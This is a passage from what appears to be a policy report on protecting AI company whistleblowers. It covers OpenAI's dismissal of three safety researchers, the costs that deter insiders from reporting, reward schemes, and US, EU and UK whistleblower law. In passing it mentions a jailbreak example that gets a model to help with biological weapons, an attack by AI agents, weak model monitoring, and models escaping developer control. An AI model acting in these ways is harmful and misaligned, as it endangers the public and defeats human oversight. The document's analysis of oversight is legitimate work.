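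The percentages may not carry over to AI either. Investors know roughly what false accounts lead to, such as fines and lawsuits, but they have much less experience of pricing a warning that a model could escape human control. One recent case offers little evidence of how they would react. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time on the day in November 2026 when Axios reported insiders' warnings about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK. The fall came in premarket trading, and nobody has shown that the warnings caused it.

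Whistleblowers may also increase the penalties a company faces. Call and three colleagues found in 2018 that when whistleblowers were involved in American enforcement actions over false financial reporting, companies received larger fines and executives received longer prison sentences. The whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, or they may have been more likely to report the worst frauds. In either case, the companies and executives were penalized for violations that the authorities had established.

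### Companies that receive more internal reports

The research on internal reports gives companies a reason to welcome them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, although managers might expect more reports to mean more wrongdoing and therefore more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch used records of nearly two million internal reports at roughly a thousand public American companies, which they obtained from NAVEX Global, a company that runs reporting hotlines for other businesses.

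Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to have less legal trouble later, after accounting for differences such as size. An increase in reporting of one standard deviation (a measure of how far companies typically are from the average) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. More reporting was also associated with smaller government fines.

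One explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. Another is that well-run companies both encourage people to speak and break fewer rules, so good management would explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. The study can't fully separate these explanations. All the companies also chose to buy the hotline service, so the results may not apply to a company that sets up a channel only because a law requires it.

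These results don't contradict those of Bowen and his colleagues, who studied accusations serious enough to become public. Many hotline reports concern everyday matters such as a dispute with a supervisor, so the two studies don't show that a company could have turned a 2.8% loss into a 20.4% saving by listening to the same complaint earlier. But neither study supports treating a large number of internal reports as a harm in itself.

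Nobody has published a comparable study of AI developers, and there may be too few of them for one. The emails about weak monitoring at OpenAI are consistent with the idea that early reports can save a company money. Acting on the emails would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, but by November it was facing a state lawsuit and questions from Congress.

### Frank discussion among staff

People speak less openly if they expect a colleague to repeat their words to a reporter. In his reply to the "Right to Warn" letter, Achiam argued that safety researchers had been free to discuss catastrophic risk in public because they had kept their companies' secrets. He expected product teams to stop inviting them to sensitive meetings if they claimed a right to disclose secrets. Safety researchers would then lose influence over decisions, and the public could end up less safe even if no secrets leaked.

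This harm is plausible, and it could be serious at a company like OpenAI, where so much of the work happens on Slack. Moving discussions into private channels would keep out spies and leakers, but also colleagues who might notice a dangerous mistake. Nobody has measured how often this happens at AI companies, so Achiam's argument remains a prediction.

Punishing leaks can also silence people, because an employee who sees a colleague dismissed for talking to the wrong person may stop raising concerns with anyone. A company that wants frank discussion therefore has to limit leaks without making staff afraid of ordinary conversation, which is much easier if the rules on who may talk to whom are clear.

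### How the recipient changes the harm

The same document can do very different amounts of damage depending on who receives it.

| Recipient | Usual duty to keep the secret | Main remaining risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | Employment contract or duty as a director | Evidence that the company knew of the problem |
| Government official | Law and the agency's own rules | An investigation, or a leak from the agency |
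| Evaluator working for the company | Contract | Disagreement about what the contract allows |
| Independent researcher | Often none | The researcher may pass it on or use it |
| Journalist or the public | None | Competitors and attackers can read it |

American law reflects this difference. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law, but only in certain circumstances. Outside court proceedings, a disclosure qualifies if it meets three conditions:

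1. The person discloses the secret in confidence.
2. The recipient is a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer.
3. The only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The Act also allows someone to include a trade secret in a court document if they file it under seal, which keeps it from the public. A person who sues over retaliation may show the secret to their own lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement, it can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

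Confidentiality explains why Congress treated officials and lawyers differently from journalists. A trade secret that becomes generally known stops being a trade secret, and no court order can restore it. A federal official who improperly reveals one commits a crime, and a lawyer has a professional duty to protect what a client says. A newspaper has no such duty to the company, and its business is publishing. Secrets held by government agencies can still be stolen, however. In 2020, American officials discovered that Russian hackers had broken into several federal departments.

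The immunity also doesn't cover disclosures to an independent AI safety researcher, even one who promises to keep the secret and understands it better than any official. Congress may have had good reason to choose a rule that courts can apply easily, since anybody can call themselves a researcher. But the rule suits AI poorly, because much of the relevant expertise is outside government. An insider who wants expert advice without the legal risk has to leave out the secret, get the company's permission, or go through a lawyer or an official.

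The third condition excludes even more of what AI insiders might want to report. A researcher who believes that a new architecture is dangerous, but knows of no law against it, isn't reporting a suspected violation. The immunity therefore may not cover the researcher's disclosure to a government AI office, even though that office is the recipient least likely to leak the information. A law that protects reports of danger would need to address trade secrets explicitly to close this gap.

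Courts may also require proof before they apply the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity and asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case. The judge refused, because the facts didn't yet establish that he had taken the documents only to report wrongdoing, and ordered him to return them. The Act also does not authorize anyone to obtain documents unlawfully. Although it shields people from trade-secret claims, it does not stop their employer from firing them.

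### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026 involved almost all of these harms. All three had worked on a method of monitoring AI before they joined the company. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. This "chain of thought" gives researchers clues about how a model reaches its decisions. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that urged developers to preserve these chains of thought.

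In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni told the Journal that he had removed company secrets from it before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

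Korbak also had reason to talk to Greenblatt, because he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and METR had hired Greenblatt to help interpret the agents' logs. Korbak said he had communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Within weeks of The Information's article about Astra, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October.

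OpenAI said that day that three employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI did not identify the information or the outside organisation in either statement.

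### The researchers' denial and OpenAI's reply

The researchers gave three different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR and gave him no details in writing. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove that access.

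Wang told the Journal that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and not shared its contents with anyone. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access, but did not explain what else Wang had done. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They can protect secrets if a phone is stolen, but they also erase evidence that might have shown whether Korbak leaked anything.

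On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. In it, they denied being the source of The Information's article (Khushi, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*). They later told the Journal that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denied giving confidential information to The Information.

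Most of the letter was about the future. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. They also wanted written rules for working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). They warned that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

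OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes the full statement, in which the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors but said a public back-and-forth would not be productive. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

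### The letter from Congress

In their 29 October letter to Sam Altman, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats also asked about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

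The lawmakers set OpenAI a deadline of 13 November, but no public reply had come to light by late that month. A letter from members of the minority party can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, can't compel an answer. California sued three days after the deadline, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's testing, not the dismissals. There is also no public sign that the three researchers have sued.

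### Why both sides cite the case

People who worry about leaks can cite the case as evidence that secrets are hard to protect once safety staff work closely with outsiders. Details of an important design had apparently reached the press, and some of the staff under suspicion had used an unapproved app to exchange disappearing messages with an outside researcher. OpenAI can also point out that it had tolerated much public criticism. Balesni wrote on X in September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he could say so.

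People who worry about retaliation think OpenAI used confidentiality as a pretext for removing critics. They say the company fired three prominent safety advocates at once without giving a reason that outsiders could check. OpenAI had itself assigned Korbak to work with METR. All three had pressed for measures that could slow or restrict the company's work, and Wang had helped to popularise the idea of "pacing" AI development.

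The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The timing fits a real search for a leak, which began after the article about Astra, but it also fits a company that had grown tired of its critics. Thezvi notes that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to withhold a good explanation. Another reason may be its experience in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said OpenAI had told him exactly which document was at issue, and he described it as harmless brainstorming that he had shared with three outside researchers. Thezvi thinks being so specific made OpenAI look worse.

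The effect on other employees is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on who is right. If staff don't know what the three did wrong, they can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but caution would be a reasonable response to what OpenAI has told the public. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November the company agreed terms under which one group of outside assessors must involve it before any substantive conversation with staff it hasn't approved. This makes accidental leaks less likely, but OpenAI also learns who wanted to talk.

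OpenAI could answer its critics without publishing any secrets. It could show its evidence confidentially to a reviewer both sides trust, who could then say whether the three researchers broke a clear rule and whether anyone else had done the same and kept their job. If the researchers sued, a court could examine the same evidence under seal. Until someone independent has seen it, the case is equally weak evidence that safety researchers leak secrets and that OpenAI fires people for warning about danger.

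## What keeps AI insiders silent, and would rewards change that?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Whatever the company's real reason, the dismissals showed AI company staff how much they could lose over contact with outsiders. A government that relies on insiders needs them to speak despite such risks. Employees have several reasons to keep quiet, and a law that removes one may leave the others in place.

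### What a report can cost

Most OpenAI staff work "at will", as Transformer notes, which means the company can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissal in retaliation for a report, but the employee has to show that the report led to the dismissal, and the employer can often point to another reason, such as a missed deadline or a breach of policy.

A company can also punish someone without firing them. In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI says some employers move the whistleblower to another team and leave the people responsible for the misconduct in place. One AI insider told AIWI they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" if they used their company's official channel. A researcher who stops getting interesting projects would struggle to prove in court that this was retaliation.

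Winning in court may not make up for what a whistleblower has lost. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident, and the company put him under surveillance and disciplined him. He won both of the legal cases he brought, but received only about £10,000 and was still out of work when AIWI published its account of him in 2026.

At AI companies, much of the potential loss is in shares. Employees usually receive a grant that vests over several years, and they lose the unvested shares if they lose the job. If the company's value has risen since the grant, a new employer's offer may not make up for the lost shares.

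When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, he risked losing shares that had already vested. They were worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. Unvested shares give any company a similar hold over its staff, even without an unusual contract.

Foreign workers may also lose the right to live where they work. In the United States, someone who loses their job while on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Ganz and Koch slightly overstate the danger when they write that a noncitizen technology worker fired for whistleblowing will have their visa revoked. But 60 days is very little time to find a job after a public dispute, and a retaliation case can take years.

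Ganz and Koch want the government to let foreign workers who report wrongdoing stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their claims. For whistleblowers who live abroad, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreign witnesses who help law enforcement. These visas could help investigators uncover AI chip smuggling, for example, since the people who know most about it may never have worked in America.

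### Contracts and leak investigations

A confidentiality agreement can silence someone even if no court would enforce it, because the employee has to risk a lawsuit to find out. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI founder Karl Koch distinguishes what the law allows from what insiders believe it allows. Lawyers can help correct mistaken beliefs, but only for employees who ask. Koch described a former Google employee who had raised concerns about research misconduct. The employee happened to have a friend who knew a suitable lawyer, and had happened to use the word "fraud" in an internal email, which later helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law.

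A forced arbitration clause obliges an employee to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so the public may never hear the evidence. Meta used such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, to stop her promoting *Careless People*, her 2025 book about the company. Transformer reports that at a public event in London later that year, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook. She had still been able to testify to a US Senate subcommittee that April, so the restriction limited her communication with readers more than with legislators.

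Staying anonymous avoids some of these dangers, but companies can investigate leaks. According to AIWI, insiders revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and identify employees who could have seen the information. An insider who knows about such a tool may hesitate to give a journalist the details that would make a warning convincing.

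### A small field

An AI researcher who reports an employer has far fewer places to look for work than a nurse, who can apply to hundreds of other hospitals. Koch estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious dangers, and they work for a handful of companies that hire from one another. Those companies have their own secrets and may not want to hire someone known for disclosing an employer's. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, so a whistleblower may also lose friends.

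But a company competing hard for a particular engineer might overlook a past disclosure. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Of the six named whistleblowers whom AIWI followed, three later founded organisations that hold AI companies to account and one still works for the company they criticised. These are good outcomes, but the field can't support many more such organisations, and an engineer who wants to keep building AI may not want to run one.

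### What AI staff know about their reporting channels

People may also keep quiet because they think nobody will act. Ganz and Koch call this the main deterrent to whistleblowing. They recommend deadlines like those in the EU's whistleblowing directive, under which the recipient must acknowledge a report within 7 days and tell the whistleblower within 3 months what has happened.

AIWI has asked AI company staff about this directly. It recruited people for an anonymous survey in 2025 by circulating a separate link for each company through its own network, and later by a public appeal. Koch described these results on the podcast while the survey was still open:

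- 55% worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch did not say how many people had answered. If there were only 20, the 55% would be 11 people. The sample also wasn't random. It came from the network of a group that supports whistleblowers, and people in that network probably think about the subject more than their colleagues do. The survey could therefore overstate how much staff distrust government. People in the network should also be more likely to know their company's policy, so ignorance of the policies may be even more common among other staff.

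Some employees are afraid even to ask about their company's procedures. One told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire." At least one former insider reports in AIWI's *AI Companies* that managers were automatically notified when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, the training itself could discourage reports.

Companies could at least publish their whistleblowing policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of its assessment of AI developers, records that OpenAI had done so. Google replied that its code of conduct was public and that it had several internal whistleblowing policies. Anthropic's policy was still private, but Transformer reported late that year that the company was about to release it. Another company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for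 publication.

AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says it will check that respondents are genuine by controlling how they reach the survey, asking questions that only insiders could answer, and removing contradictory responses. All questions are optional, including the employer's name, so the results may be hard to compare between companies. AIWI says it doesn't intend to rank them.

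Fear and ignorance of the rules may not explain all the silence. In an interview study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to do anything about them. The study covered AI and software engineers in finance, chip-making and research as well as technology, so it describes everyday engineering work better than the position of someone who has found a catastrophic risk at a frontier developer. But engineers who are used to letting small problems pass may do the same with a large one.

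### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's study gives the most detailed picture of what whistleblowers go through, though none of its cases concern frontier AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. About three-quarters happened in the United States, and 43% concerned governments. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews and press reports to collect 58 facts about it.

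Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. For example, the employer retaliated in 17 of the 30 cases, and it was unclear whether the employer did so in three others. The true share is therefore between 57% (17 of 30) and 67% (20 of 30).

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The retaliation included harassment | 27–37% |
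| The retaliation included unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |
| They acted at least partly from moral motives | at least 87% |
| They acted at least partly from a grudge | at least 33% |
| They sought anonymity | 13% |
| Fear of retaliation discouraged them | 43–83% |
| Social pressure discouraged them | 47–77% |
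| Doubt that anyone would act discouraged them | 40–83% |

Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. At least two-thirds first spoke within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Two of the four who sought anonymity were later identified.

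None of these figures shows how often people stay silent, because everyone in the sample spoke. For the same reason, the data would not reflect a threat that frightened everyone into silence. If 100 employees saw wrongdoing, 90 said nothing, nine reported it without result and one became famous, a study of famous whistleblowers would include only the last. Its results would be the same if 900 people had said nothing.

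The sample also distorts what happens to people who do speak. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, because retaliation makes a good news story, or less, because an employer may find it easier to punish someone whom no journalist is following. Beri and Baker think the 13% figure for anonymity is too low, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known. They also collected information about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and did not report it, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

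Their results are still useful as a list of dangers that real people faced. The results also suggest that protection from retaliation alone would not be enough, since doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of punishment.

### The case for paying whistleblowers

LawAI calls a ban on retaliation an efficient way to encourage people to come forward, but a ban can't make a rival company hire a whistleblower it distrusts. A reward could compensate for those lost job prospects without requiring the whistleblower to prove retaliation.

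Paying whistleblowers seems to help expose and deter fraud. Employees exposed a larger share of fraud in health care, where rewards are common, than elsewhere, and accounting fraud fell after the SEC began paying for tips. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They also cite Givati's mathematical model, in which the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer gains and what the whistleblower loses by speaking. Both are large in AI, because a company could gain enormously from breaking a rule and an insider may give up a very well-paid career.

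Beri and Baker therefore recommend paying AI whistleblowers at least the 10–30% of penalties that the SEC pays, and more if the penalties are small. They say auditors might receive less, since finding problems is already their job. They also advise governments to introduce rewards gradually, because companies could use a very generous scheme as an excuse to resist audits.

Rewards could also affect whom insiders tell. The SEC pays for original information, and Koch warned on the podcast that someone who goes to the press first may lose the reward. That gives people a reason to approach an official who must keep trade secrets confidential, but also to delay telling the public, which could be dangerous if the official is slow to act.

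### Would money drive out conscience?

Critics worry that payment could discourage people who would have reported without it. An engineer may see reporting as a duty, but if there is a reward, colleagues may suspect greed and the engineer may feel less proud of reporting. Economists call this crowding out. If it deters more people than the reward attracts, the number of reports falls.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested several ways of encouraging reports in experimental surveys of more than 2,000 American employees. They found that offering money would sometimes reduce reporting. The participants were responding to imagined situations, and people may be more willing to turn down a reward in a survey than when they are about to lose their income. The review that Beri and Baker cite describes the experimental evidence on whether money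 crowds out other motives for reporting as conflicting.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample acted partly from conscience, and a reward might have put off most of them by crowding out that motive. But the sample is weak evidence of how many extra people a reward would attract, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. People who would have spoken only for money had little reason to come forward, so few of them could have entered the sample.

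Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. That seems right where the law sets large penalties for clear violations. It is less convincing for small payments, which could make a report look mercenary while covering far less than the insider loses by making it.

### A reward compared with an engineer's pay

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, or about $245,000 to $317,000. At that rate, losing two years of unvested shares would cost an engineer roughly $490,000 to $635,000, plus any lost salary.

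California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and offers no reward to the person who reports one. If the state added a scheme like the SEC's, the whistleblower would receive 10% to 30% of the penalty. For a maximum penalty, that is $100,000 to $300,000, or about two to six and a half months of the engineer's total pay. Raising the percentage would not solve the problem, because two years without work would cost the engineer about $1.1 million, more than the entire penalty. Beri and Baker also say that a reward must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, a company and an insider could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

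A case with several violations could pay more. The SEC's awards in financial year 2024 averaged about $5.4 million per person, because the penalties behind them were much larger. Ganz and Koch want fines for retaliation to be a proportion of a company's revenue. If legislators set fines for safety violations the same way, a 1% fine on revenue of $5 billion would be $50 million, and a 10% reward would be $5 million. An engineer might well risk a career for that much, but some people might also be tempted to exaggerate.

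Ganz and Koch's recommendations focus on compensating whistleblowers for losses from retaliation and do not include rewards. Ideally, they say, a court should double an employee's lost pay, and the law should state that equity counts as pay. An engineer who lost a year's work would then receive about $1.1 million, or $480,000 to $624,000 if the court counted only cash pay. Compensation of this size does more for a punished whistleblower than any reward that SB 53's penalties could fund. But the whistleblower must prove retaliation to receive it, so it does not help someone whose employer behaved properly but whom nobody else will hire.

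Neither payment helps much if the authority is unlikely to act. Suppose the engineer expects a report to cost a year's pay, $557,000, and would receive a $300,000 reward only if the authority acted. On a simple economic view, the report is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds that cost. The expected benefit is the chance of action multiplied by the sum of the reward and the value the engineer places on stopping the danger. The table shows how high that value would have to be.

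| Chance that the authority acts | Without a reward | With a $300,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.8 million | $2.5 million |
| 60% | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |

The chances in this example are invented, and few people put a dollar value on their moral commitment. But the example shows why the respondents' doubts about government matter so much. Raising the chance of action from 20% to 60% lowers the bar by almost $1.9 million, while the reward lowers it by $300,000. The reward would backfire if the offer of money reduced the engineer's moral commitment by more than that $300,000.

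## Which authorities protect AI insiders and can act on their reports?

An AI insider deciding whether to report a danger needs to know whether the law protects her from retaliation by her employer, and whether the official who receives her report can do anything about the danger. Whistleblower laws deal mostly with retaliation. The official's powers come from other laws, few of which apply to unreleased AI models.

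The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected staff in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, as LawAI explains. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would do the same for AI, but it is still a bill. State law therefore matters more, especially in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Staff in London or the European Union have different rights.

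| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law or regulation | Managers; government agencies | Enforce the law in question |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' risk staff | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | Managers; the state attorney general; federal authorities | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
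| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Managers; public bodies | Depends on the body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to staff or the public | Managers; government agencies | Depends on the agency |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Internal channels; national authorities; the EU's AI Office; sometimes the public | The AI Office can demand records, test models, seek fines and have models taken off the EU market |
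| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Breaches of legal duties; dangers to health or safety | Employers; listed regulators; sometimes others | Depends on the regulator |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies | Fraud against shareholders; violations of SEC rules | Managers; federal agencies; Congress | The SEC can investigate and penalise |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; unaddressed dangers; security lapses | Managers; agencies; the Attorney General; Congress | Nothing new |

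### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 strongly protects a Californian who has seen her employer break a rule. It covers reports to a manager as well as to the government, and it bans company policies that forbid such reports. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

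In an example from LawAI, a company's own tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting designed to get around its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government.

Some legislatures have closed this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York and Illinois both use this wording, and so does the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations, but they overlook Illinois. The two states' rules differ. A worker in New York normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to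 a public body, although she can skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts applying the federal standard have not required the danger to be catastrophic. A leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. The judges considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

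AI warnings would differ quite sharply on the same questions. A tester who says that a model due out next month gives working instructions for a pathogen can point to a serious harm, a date and a test result. A general warning like Jacob Coxon's, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is about a much worse harm but isn't tied to a particular model or test. A court might well find that it is not "specific", however sincere.

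A legislature could also protect staff who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected when California's expert group seemed to make such a breach a condition of protection. They argued that companies could then reduce their exposure by writing weaker policies. Existing laws avoid this, they noted, by basing protection on how serious and likely the danger is. For instance, federal law protects a railway worker who reports a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, regardless of the railway's policies.

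### What California added in 2026

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but its requirements are strict. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

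The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. LawAI criticised a similar list in an earlier draft for leaving out cases such as a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final law lowered the draft's threshold from 100 people to 50 but still doesn't list conventional explosives.

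The more common complaint is that SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The draft that LawAI examined would have covered contractors too. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that some AI companies lobbied against the bill, and that internet freedom advocates now consider the law too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively.

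The critics are right that the definition leaves out people who could see a serious danger. A researcher who tests whether models can help with weapons clearly qualifies. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have qualified. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that nobody has switched on a monitoring system might have to ask a lawyer whether monitoring is part of her job. That uncertainty is a serious defect because the law is meant to reassure people before they speak.

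But SB 53 also helps other employees indirectly. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks either rule violates California law, so any of its employees in the state can report it under section 1102.5. For example, a software engineer at a large developer is now legally protected when reporting that the company ignored its own safety framework.

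This brings back some of the problem that Bullock and Arnold described, because a company that promises less in its framework gives most of its staff less to report. Risk staff can still report a catastrophic danger whatever the framework contains, but their colleagues can only compare what the company did with what it promised.

The law also tries to make internal reports work better. A large frontier developer must give risk staff an anonymous channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and brief its officers and directors on these reports at least once a quarter. At a company where warnings tend to stall with managers, the board should then at least hear about those sent through the channel. OpenAI was already subject to these rules in 2026, when two employees emailed executives about weak monitoring. But their emails may not have counted as reports through the anonymous channel,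 so the duty to brief directors may not have applied.

SB 53 would probably not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if the company objected to their contact with outsiders. The law protects disclosures to managers, certain colleagues, the attorney general and federal authorities. It does not mention journalists, independent researchers or evaluators such as METR.

### Europe and Britain

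The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than any of the American laws. It requires member states to protect employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach through work, along with colleagues who helped them. It also covers breaches that have not happened but are "very likely to occur", and conduct that is lawful but defeats the purpose of an EU rule. A whistleblower can sometimes go to the press and keep this protection, for instance if she reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if she has reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

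These rights have covered breaches of the AI Act itself only since 2 August 2026, when Article 87 of the Act, which extends the Directive to the Act's rules, took effect. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not delay Article 87. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, had opened its anonymous reporting tool on 24 November 2025. For about eight months, insiders could use the tool but lacked the Directive's protection unless what they reported also breached an EU law the Directive already covered, such as the rules on product safety or personal data.

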